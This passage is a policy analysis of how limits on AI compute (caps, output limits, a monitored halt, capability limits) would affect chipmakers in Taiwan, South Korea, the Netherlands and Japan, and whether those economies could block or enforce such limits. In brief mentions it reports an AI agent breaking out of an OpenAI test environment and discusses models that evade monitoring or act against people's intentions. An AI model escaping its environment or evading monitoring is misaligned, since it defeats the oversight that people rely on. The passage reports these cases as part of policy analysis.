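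Older research on memory chips suggests the opposite. *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) modeled trade in an early generation of these chips and used a price elasticity of demand of −1.8. As memory became cheaper, manufacturers put it into products that had never contained any, so sales grew faster than prices fell. AI may well be similar, since many possible uses are worthwhile only if running a model is cheap.

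The recent growth of AI spending doesn't establish whether the elasticity of demand is more negative than −1. Developers spent more as the price of a given amount of computation fell over the years, but models also became much more useful, so developers would have bought more chips even at a constant price. A cleaner test would need a sudden change in supply, such as an earthquake that closed a factory, while demand stayed the same.

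Buyers' budgets also limit how far prices can rise. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. If its compute had cost 23% more, the bill would have been 71% of revenue. Anthropic could pay that for a while with investors' money, but it would eventually have to raise its own prices or buy less. The formula ignores this limit, so it gives absurd results for large cuts. At a constant elasticity of −0.5, it implies that halving chip output would double chipmakers' revenue.

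Demand for one component can be much less elastic than demand for compute as a whole. Suppose HBM accounts for a tenth of the cost of AI compute and every accelerator needs it. If the price of HBM rises by 10%, compute costs only 1% more. If the elasticity of demand for compute is −2, buyers will want 2% less compute and therefore 2% less HBM, which gives HBM an elasticity of −0.2. If accelerators made up half the cost, their elasticity would be −1 by the same reasoning.

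An elasticity of −0.5 therefore seems reasonable for processors in the first year or so of a modest limit on output. Over five or ten years it is probably closer to −1 or more negative still, and the gain from scarcity would disappear.

Even in the first year, the gains might not go to companies in the chip-producing economies. Nvidia buys processors from TSMC and sells finished accelerators, so it could raise its prices and keep most of the increase unless TSMC raised its own prices too. If governments auctioned the permits to produce chips, most of the extra revenue would go to their treasuries, which could use it for compensation.

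Samsung, SK hynix and other memory makers could lose from a limit on accelerators even while TSMC gains. Each accelerator needs a certain amount of HBM, so 10% fewer accelerators means about 10% less demand for HBM, and the treaty wouldn't make HBM itself scarce. Under a limit on HBM output, memory makers would gain and TSMC would be short of orders.

### Entrants, contracts and half-built factories

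High prices attract competitors. Samsung's foundry business has a tiny share of the market and would like to win some of TSMC's customers, as would Intel and Rapidus, a Japanese company with large public subsidies. China's CXMT would have similar ambitions in memory. A leading-edge factory takes several years to build and longer to get running well, so TSMC could charge high prices for some time. A treaty that limited every factory in the world would keep new competitors out for longer, but any country that stayed outside it would have more to gain from making chips.

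Owners of existing accelerators would also compete with chipmakers. If new chips became 23% more expensive, owners would use their old ones for longer, and used H100s would be easier to sell. Some of the gain from scarcity would go to companies that already held many chips, mostly the five American hyperscalers.

Long-term contracts delay any change in price. A memory maker that has promised to deliver HBM in 2028 at a fixed price can't charge more if a treaty makes HBM scarce, so the customer benefits instead. Cloud companies with uncommitted capacity would gain immediately, as those that sold short-term compute to Anthropic already have.

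Contracts protect chip producers when demand falls, though less than their size suggests. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion with six cloud companies over ten years and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic 也在给云厂商打工*. Downing puts Anthropic's accelerator contracts at $800 billion, which probably covers a different set of deals. Those payments would go mainly to cloud companies and chip designers. TSMC and SK hynix would depend on what those companies had ordered from them, and a cloud company that still received Anthropic's money would have no obvious need to spend it on more chips.

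A developer also has to be able to pay for the chips it ordered. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Broadcom is backing a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic. Some of the loss could therefore fall on Broadcom if Anthropic ran out of money. Many contracts release both sides if a new law makes it illegal to carry them out, and lawyers would argue for years about whether a compute cap did that.

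Factories under construction would turn some gains into losses. Suppose a chipmaker is expanding its capacity by 30% when a treaty cuts output to 10% below today's level. Once the new factories open, 31% of its capacity is idle. If depreciation already costs the company 20% of its revenue, the expansion adds another 6 percentage points, which would use up more than half of the 11% gain in revenue.

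TSMC's managers and shareholders have planned for a much larger company in 2030, so revenue 11% above today's would badly disappoint them, as well as Taiwan's finance ministry.

### Turning HBM lines back to ordinary memory

If AI demand fell, memory makers could limit their losses by using more of their wafers for ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. HBM is made of DRAM chips, and Samsung and SK hynix form the memory cells with much the same machines they use for laptop memory. An HBM maker would therefore refuse to sell HBM for less than the same wafer would earn as ordinary memory, which sets a minimum price for HBM.

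But the added supply would lower the price of ordinary memory. Suppose 25% of all DRAM wafers go to HBM, and a strict compute cap leads producers to switch half of those to ordinary memory. Ordinary memory then gets 87.5% of the wafers instead of 75%, so its output rises by a sixth. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, its price falls by about 27% and revenue from it falls by about 14%.

This calculation counts only the extra supply. A cap could also reduce demand for ordinary DRAM, because data centers buy large amounts of it. Together, the two effects might lower memory prices about as much as the Bank of Korea's combined shock. Phone and laptop makers, including Samsung's own device division, would benefit from the lower prices.

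Some of the investment in HBM would have no second use. The machines that drill vertical connections through memory chips and stack them are much less useful for ordinary DRAM. SK hynix sells more HBM than Samsung does, so it has more of this equipment to lose.

TSMC could also make more phone and laptop processors on its advanced lines, but only if there were demand for them, and Apple wouldn't sell many more phones just because TSMC had room to make their processors. If TSMC cut prices, some designers would move older products to newer processes, but TSMC would earn less profit from these than from AI chips. Its advanced packaging lines would be even harder to fill, since AI accelerators are their main product.

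Converting factories to non-AI products can keep most of them open after a compute cap, but it lowers the prices of those products too. South Korea would suffer more than Taiwan because so much of its recent gain came from higher memory prices.

### A halt enforced by monitoring chips

During the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, owners could keep running existing models in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking and allow owners more freedom.

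Chipmakers would face a glut soon after the halt began, because developers would no longer need chips for research. A developer that uses two thirds of its compute for research and one third for customers could triple its service to customers without buying new chips. If customer demand doubled every year, that developer would have enough chips for about 19 months. An industry that used half its compute for research would have enough for a year.

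New orders could nearly stop during that time, apart from replacements and chips for permitted uses such as self-driving cars. Some buyers would still want newer chips to save electricity, but they would be in no hurry. Memory makers would lose HBM orders at the same time, and equipment makers would lose orders for new capacity.

After the glut, chip demand would depend on how useful people found models that no longer improved. A company might take ten years to find every profitable use for a model as capable as those of 2026, and chip demand could grow throughout that time. But developers would all be selling similar models, so competition would push down prices and shrink the premium that customers now pay for the best model, which helps to pay for chips.

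The monitoring system might itself create some demand for chips. If a chip with built-in monitoring could do more kinds of work with fewer inspections, owners would have a reason to replace their old chips. TSMC would make the replacements and SK hynix would supply the memory. This could bring a brief burst of orders or several years of strong sales, depending on how much freedom the new chips gave their owners.

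The length of the halt matters more to producers than its first-year cost. Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. A chipmaker can survive a two-year slump by borrowing and delaying investment, and its engineers will mostly wait for the recovery. Over twenty years, it would have to shrink or change its business. ASML might stop developing new generations of lithography machines, particularly since the draft restricts research into better chips.

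A harsher version would dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues discuss this option because a country that broke the agreement would then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to respond. They chose to leave the chips and factories in place and rely on monitoring, partly to make the agreement easier to accept. That choice is worth hundreds of billions of dollars to Taiwan and South Korea, since many of the same factories also make phone processors and ordinary memory.

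### A limit on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Unlike a compute cap, this would let a developer own any number of chips as long as its models stayed within the limits.

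*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The cost they mention falls on OpenAI. An agent broke out of one of the company's test environments in September, and they say OpenAI then suspended work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost".

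They suggest perplexity as a shared measure, following OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower number. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. For a text of *N* words with predicted probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

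loss = −(ln *p₁* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's example, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores only 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

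Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without making a model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI.

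Kaplan's third objection matters most for chip demand. If a rule limited only the first stage of training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could use the wait to look for better training methods. Both activities use a lot of chips, so a perplexity limit might move chips from one kind of training to another and leave sales almost unchanged.

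Under a fixed capability limit, developers would gradually need less compute to reach the limit. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run that takes 9,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. Under a fixed compute limit, developers could keep using the full amount and get more capable models from it. Partly for this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for setting the pace. The difference between the two limits is small for chipmakers as long as final training runs use only a small share of all chips.

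Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A strict limit on all of these could stop much frontier research, and the freed chips would then go to serving customers, as under a monitored halt. Unlike under a halt, no rule would prevent developers from buying more chips or chipmakers from building more factories. Chip sales would depend on what customers would pay for models at the permitted level.

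Such a limit might also make some customers more reliable. Developers have to fund each new generation of research while also buying capacity for a growing number of users. Hsiao (2026) says in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could ease the strain on their finances, though there is no public evidence that costs motivated the appeals in September. If a developer saved money on research and kept it, chipmakers would lose sales now but face less risk that a large customer would fail later.

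OpenAI's pause in September is the closest precedent for a capability limit, and it did no visible harm to chip producers. South Korea's chip exports set a record two months later. But only one company paused, and only briefly, with supplies already on order and rivals ready to buy whatever it didn't want. If every leading developer stopped at the same capability level for two years, it would show how much of chipmakers' business depends on the expectation of better models.

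The table compares sales under each of the five designs with today's sales. It assumes a ceiling on training runs high enough to allow models of today's size, and limits on growth and output strict enough to stop most expansion.

| Design | Chipmakers such as TSMC | Memory makers | Equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the largest training runs | Little change, because other work absorbs the chips | Little change | Little change unless chipmakers expect slower growth |
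| Limit on the growth of installed compute | Fewer sales, probably at lower prices | Fewer HBM sales, partly offset by more memory per accelerator | Large loss as expansion stops |
| Limit on chip output | Fewer sales at higher prices, so revenue could rise for a few years | Less demand for HBM, and cheaper ordinary memory after conversion | Large loss as expansion stops |
| Halt enforced by monitoring chips | Orders could nearly stop for a year or more, then depend on demand for existing models | Similar loss of HBM orders, spreading to ordinary memory | Largest loss, possibly for decades |
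| Limit on capability | Little change at first, slower growth if the limit lasts | Little change at first, slower growth if the limit lasts | Early loss if chipmakers expect the limit to last |

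## Could these economies block an international limit on compute, or help to enforce one?

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could delay a compute limit that the United States wanted and bargain over its terms, but they probably couldn't stop it. To defeat a limit they would have to keep selling chips and machines, and most of the buyers are American. Their place in the supply chain lets them withhold those goods, which is much more useful for enforcing a limit than for blocking one. They could even use this power to restrain American AI companies against Washington's wishes, although nothing they have signed so far suggests that they would try.

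### What a refusal could stop

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone who must agree before a policy can change a "veto player". These four governments come closest to being veto players when a limit depends on what happens inside their factories. Nobody could replace TSMC, SK hynix or ASML within a few years, and a few companies also dominate other steps in chip production. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco make about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

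Enforcing a limit on installed compute requires the factories' help because small errors in counting chips matter. One percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, and at a realistic speed, that many H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about two hours. Inspectors who visited only declared data centers would never find the missing chips. They would have to compare the number of chips the factories had made with the number owners declared.

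Nvidia could give American officials such a number from its own purchase records, but a Chinese official who suspected Washington of hiding chips would want TSMC to confirm it. TSMC's records would also be one of the few ways to work out how many chips were already in use when the agreement began.

One government's refusal could also give others an excuse not to take part. If a treaty required a 10% cut in HBM output and South Korea stayed out, the American memory maker Micron would lose sales to its competitors Samsung and SK hynix, and Congress would be unlikely to tolerate that for long.

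The excuse is weaker when the companies make different things. Every accelerator needs a processor, a set of memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three sets the number of accelerators:

accelerators = min(*P*, *M*, *K*)

Each accelerator needs processors, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one limits output. If Taiwan limited processors to enough for 10 million accelerators, the world would get at most 10 million, even if South Korea refused to limit high-bandwidth memory. A cap on output therefore needs the cooperation of the main producers at only one step. Neither South Korea nor Japan could veto the cap alone, but Taiwan could come close because it dominates both processors and packaging.

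### What a refusal could not stop

The United States could reduce demand for chips without Taiwan's or South Korea's agreement. Five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute. If they also buy about 70% of new chips, a US law that halved their purchases would reduce total sales by about 35%. All other buyers would have to more than double their combined orders to make up the loss, and many of them buy chips that Nvidia designs and the US government can control.

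The US government has already written a rule of roughly this reach. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced accelerators nearly everywhere and capped how many most countries could import. It exempted 18 allies and partners, including all four chip-producing economies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The rule relied on the same export powers that the US government uses against China, including the foreign direct product rule, so a later administration could try again with lower caps and fewer exemptions.

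That rule gives the US government leverage over the factories, because the chipmakers use American tools and ASML needs American light sources. During a boom, a threat to cut off TSMC isn't very credible, because Nvidia would soon have nothing to sell. The threat becomes more credible once the US government wants fewer chips.

The four also depend on the United States outside the chip trade. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and Taiwan gets most of its weapons from American companies. In 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and Japan promised $550 billion, largely to obtain lower tariffs. Governments that agreed to those sums would find it hard to refuse a treaty that an American president badly wanted.

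The United States has used this kind of pressure before, over nuclear weapons. In the 1970s South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 Taiwan closed a secret weapons program, both because the United States insisted. The comparison somewhat overstates American power, because those programs earned no money and had few defenders outside the military, whereas half of South Korea's exports are now chips.

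Washington would still benefit from these governments' cooperation. American officials can force a factory to stop selling to someone, but it would be much harder to force its managers to keep honest records or help inspectors find errors. They would probably rather offer something in return for willing help, and these governments could ask for a lot.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the island's chip industry protects it from war. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the name for this idea in *Silicon Shield* (2001). On this view, the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of chips, and China would hesitate to attack because it needs those chips too. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* supports the first claim, arguing that Taiwan's chipmaking gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security.

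Critics doubt both claims. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a chip shortage may not deter a Chinese leader who is willing to risk a war with the United States. American export controls have also weakened the claim about China, since a country that can't buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if the factories close. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, which would hardly be necessary if China's ordinary dependence were enough to deter it.

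The claim about the United States has a different weakness. A country that depends on factories near China can respond by defending them or by building its own. The United States has been building its own, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In September 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the United States make half the chips it needs and Taiwan make the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree to this.

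A Taiwanese government that believes in the silicon shield would have a security reason to resist a compute limit, apart from any concern about growth or taxes. If the world wanted far fewer AI chips, other countries would have less to fear from losing TSMC's factories. The shield would weaken only partly, because American companies would still need processors for phones, cars and weapons.

But the shield is poor leverage against Washington. It protects Taiwan only if American leaders want to defend the island, and they would be less willing to do so if Taiwan vetoed an agreement they considered vital. Taiwan would more plausibly accept the limit and ask for arms sales or a clearer security promise in return.

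### How producers could enforce a limit

Most proposals for enforcement start with a record of who owns the chips. In a 2024 paper surveying options, Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Each chip would have a unique ID number, so an inspector could trace a missing one to its last known owner. They also discussed requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs, and building chips that could not be used in such runs without permission from several parties. They warned that careless versions of these measures could invade privacy or concentrate power.

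A registry would be more reliable if several countries kept separate accounts. Suppose each accelerator uses eight stacks of HBM, and South Korea reports that its companies and Micron shipped 80 million stacks, enough for 10 million accelerators. If Taiwan reports only 9 million processors, inspectors would need to find either a million missing processors or 8 million unused stacks of memory. Both governments would earn tax revenue from unreported sales, so each would have a reason to underreport, but it would be harder for them to do so by matching amounts.

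Registries record sales, but owners can move chips afterwards. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) suggests one remedy. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China, but not what the chip was computing. Nvidia would have to build the feature into its designs, so adopting it depends more on the United States than on Taiwan.

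Other proposals use access to chips as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had approved how they regulate AI. The states that control the supply chain would refuse to supply any country that attracted AI developers by leaving them unregulated, which the paper calls a "compute haven". The scheme is easier for producers to accept because it builds on today's export controls and because most customers would qualify, so sales would continue.

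Scher and colleagues go further. Their draft agreement would have inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data center. They expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the United States and China on the agreement's executive council, though they argue that it works best with few parties. The Netherlands would have a strong claim to a seat because of ASML.

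However, stopping ASML's deliveries would take a long time to make a difference. Suppose the world has 330 units of AI compute, 230 of which were added in the past year. If ASML stopped delivering machines and chip output stayed at 230 units a year, the stock would still grow by 70% in the next year and 41% in the year after. TSMC could stop growth much sooner by shipping fewer chips. A Dutch threat to withhold machines is more useful against a country that plans to build new factories than against one that already has chips.

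### What the four governments have signed

In May 2024, South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where it, Japan and the Netherlands were among the countries that backed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers recognized that an AI system able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and they agreed to work on identifying when a model becomes too dangerous, but they did not promise to limit compute. Taiwan, which most countries don't recognize as a state, was absent.

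The three governments also signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. They were evidently willing to differ from Washington over a non-binding text.

Since then, the summits have moved further from limits. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Dawn reported. The United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed the final declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

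The four have put more effort into Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Absent | Joined | Joined | Joined |
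| Pax Silica Declaration | Takes part without signing | Signed December 2025 | Signed June 2026 | Signed December 2025 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Signed | Due to sign later | Signed |

The group's purpose is nearly the opposite of limiting compute. At its June 2026 summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). Thirty-five governments signed a separate statement there supporting "pro-innovation regulation". They included South Korea and Japan, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that Japan had signed.

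Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed up to Pax Silica while he was lobbying Washington over the MATCH Act. His reasons were mainly economic. The Government of the Netherlands expects membership to bring financing for AI and jobs in the high-tech sector, and to help the country keep its leading role in chips (*The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Tom's Hardware describes the first countries' signatures as non-binding (*US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*), so joining committed the Dutch to little, and it gave them another way to reach American officials.

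Taiwan sent its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, to the June summit as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, 2026). It has endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement (Startmag, *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*). Taiwan's foreign ministry said that cooperation on supply chains would help expand the island's room to take part in world affairs (Central News Agency). An AI treaty that gave Taiwan a recognized role might be attractive for the same reason.

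The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 comes closer to restraint, but only toward China. Ten countries, including Japan and South Korea, agreed to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They plan to set up working groups, and Helberg expected the Netherlands to sign the following week (박 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). If officials from these countries learn to work together to trace chips for this purpose, they could later do the same to enforce a general limit on compute.

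The State Department has also drafted a letter warning the 35 governments against joining rival initiatives, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Lazarus (2026), in *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*). The draft didn't name China or the AI organization that China founded in July, and officials had not sent it by early September, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A government that received such a letter would still think carefully before joining a compute agreement that the United States opposed.

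Britain is offering a milder alternative. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these measures would directly reduce chip sales.

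None of the four governments appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected the compact in the first days after Burnham announced it on November 30. Japan and South Korea belong to the G20 and will have to take a position. The Netherlands is represented through the European Union and sometimes attends as a guest, while China's membership makes an invitation to Taiwan very unlikely. In September 2026, G20 innovation ministers agreed on a statement supporting pro-innovation policy, with Japan, South Korea and China taking part (Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026)). Japan and South Korea could support both that statement and the compact without contradiction.

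### Their own plans to build AI

These governments also want to use the chips. President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His government chose five teams in 2025 to develop Korean models, and Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and Korean companies. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, and its leaders say they want it to be the world's friendliest country for AI developers. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, talks of making Taiwan an "AI island".

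Dutch plans are much smaller. The government has put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, and is helping to pay for a €200 million AI center in Groningen. ASML's stake in Mistral is a larger investment than either.

Capping training runs at the level of today's leading models wouldn't interfere with most of this, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put nearly all of it under inspection. South Korea might therefore object to such a treaty as a buyer of chips as well as a seller, and ask for a guaranteed share of the computing it still allowed.

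Those 260,000 chips also give South Korea some power to block a limit, independent of its exports. One country of that size would make little difference to a limit meant only to slow the growth of the world's compute, but one country with a large cluster could defeat a limit meant to stop everyone from training a dangerous system. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, South Korea's new chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour.

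### A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China agreed to cap installed compute and asked the chip-producing economies to join, American and Chinese companies would cut their orders under their own countries' laws. Chip producers would therefore lose most of the affected sales before South Korea or Taiwan voted on joining. They could look for customers elsewhere, such as the Gulf states, but the US government could block sales of Nvidia's chips and use the foreign direct product rule to block sales of most others.

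Refusing would then bring these governments few sales and a dispute with the world's two largest economies. They would do better to cooperate in exchange for concessions. South Korea could ask for compensation and a share of permitted compute, the Netherlands for a seat on the council, and Japan for protection of its companies' trade secrets during inspections. Negotiating these demands could easily take a year or more, a long delay if AI is advancing as quickly as the treaty's supporters fear.

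Taiwan would be the hardest case. Its government would worry that Washington had traded away part of Taiwan's security to get Beijing's signature. It would refuse to let Chinese inspectors into TSMC's factories, both to protect the company's methods and because China claims the island. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state.

Diplomats have got around this problem before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under arrangements that involve the United States, even though Taiwan lost its membership in the early 1970s. Inspectors from countries that both sides trusted could count chips on similar terms. China would have to believe their figures, which would be harder than believing inspections of Taiwan's power reactors because the chip inspectors would also be checking on the United States.

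### A limit proposed by middle powers against Washington's wishes

Middle powers are countries with real influence but less than that of the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that they increasingly recognise the need to cooperate on AI, and that Britain should lead. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues propose a much more ambitious plan in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would agree not to build superintelligence, check one another's compliance and restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. As more countries joined, the pressure on the rest would rise until even a superpower found it too costly to refuse.

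The chip-producing economies would be the most important members of such a coalition. If Taiwan refused to ship more than an agreed number of processors, American companies would have to rely on the chips they already owned and on the smaller output of factories in the United States. South Korea could do much the same with HBM, since Micron couldn't supply everyone.

Washington's technological leverage would be nearly useless here, because cutting TSMC off from American tools, or ASML from its light sources, would further reduce the supply of chips when Washington wanted more. It would instead apply pressure through tariffs and its defense commitments. Taiwan would probably give in rather than risk losing American protection. South Korea and Japan also have nuclear-armed neighbors, and few of their voters would give up an alliance to prevent harm from AI that has not yet occurred.

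The Netherlands has more freedom, since the European Union negotiates on trade for its members and can respond to economic coercion with countermeasures. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy reduces its bargaining power. Other European governments have offered the Dutch little beyond sympathy, even over the MATCH Act. A Dutch government that proposed a compute limit would probably face opposition from both ASML and Washington.

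Britain's position shows how hard it is to lead such a coalition. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejects Burnham's push for global AI rules, while Burnham has been building a defense partnership on AI with the United States. Britain also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

A coalition of middle powers could more realistically begin by collecting information. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could report how many accelerators, memory stacks and key tools their companies sell, and let a body they all trusted compare the totals. Nvidia and its customers would object to sharing commercial secrets, and the US government might complain on their behalf. But no company would lose orders, so there would be much less reason to retaliate, and the totals would already be available if a later US government decided to support a limit.

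## What has led producers in other industries to accept limits on their sales?

Producers have mostly accepted limits when they could profit from them or expected harsher rules if they refused. DuPont backed limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer partly because it could sell expensive replacements. Japanese memory makers gave in to an American threat in 1986 and then earned large profits from higher prices. American tobacco growers gave up a protected market position in exchange for cash. Climate negotiations have offered oil exporters few such benefits, and some have obstructed the talks for decades. A compute limit could offer chip producers some of these benefits, but unlike the other producers, they would be limiting a business at the height of its profits.

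### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, spent the next decade resisting most restrictions. But in 1986 it endorsed an international limit. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000.

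*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's acceptance of limits on CFCs mainly to the company's commercial interests. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, American CFC factories had too much capacity, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. Customers could afford the higher price because the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were cheap, so the market would exist only if governments restricted CFCs.

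Regulation is the main rival explanation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and won a settlement requiring the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. NRDC's own account, *Clean Air Warrior*, describes the settlement as leverage for a treaty, because American companies would be at a disadvantage if only their government banned CFCs. They had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market after the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, while European producers kept selling. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not favor European producers.

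The timing suggests that substitutes made a treaty acceptable to DuPont but were not enough to make it want one without the threat of regulation. DuPont knew of several substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. It changed its position only after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and strict American rules looked likely again.

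DuPont said the science led it to decide in 1988 to stop making CFCs, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had really made that choice two years earlier. Some political scientists also give much of the credit to a network of atmospheric researchers who persuaded both government officials and DuPont. Their account is compatible with the others, since there would have been no threat of regulation without the research.

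The Multilateral Fund explains the behavior of other countries better than it explains DuPont's, because rich countries created it in 1990, four years after DuPont changed its position. Its purpose was to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Those countries used few CFCs at the time, but their use was growing quickly, and they could have made the treaty fail by staying out. The Fund has also paid producers directly. It agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC factories and later up to $385 million to stop making a successor chemical.

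DuPont gained less than it had hoped because Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. The Intercept (2018) reported that DuPont's coolant business, now called Chemours, later sought American officials' help to promote its newest products and hold off more environmentally friendly ones. So a company that has profited from one limit can still oppose later ones.

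### Oil exporters and climate negotiations

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, and those policies lower the value of the other group's. Politics becomes "existential" when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance.

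Saudi Arabia loses income when other countries burn less oil, and it tried to undermine a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. This differs from the usual account, in which countries do too little because they hope to benefit from others' efforts. A country that only wanted to do that would be pleased if others burned less oil. South Korea would likewise lose sales if American companies bought fewer AI chips, whether or not it joined an agreement to limit compute.

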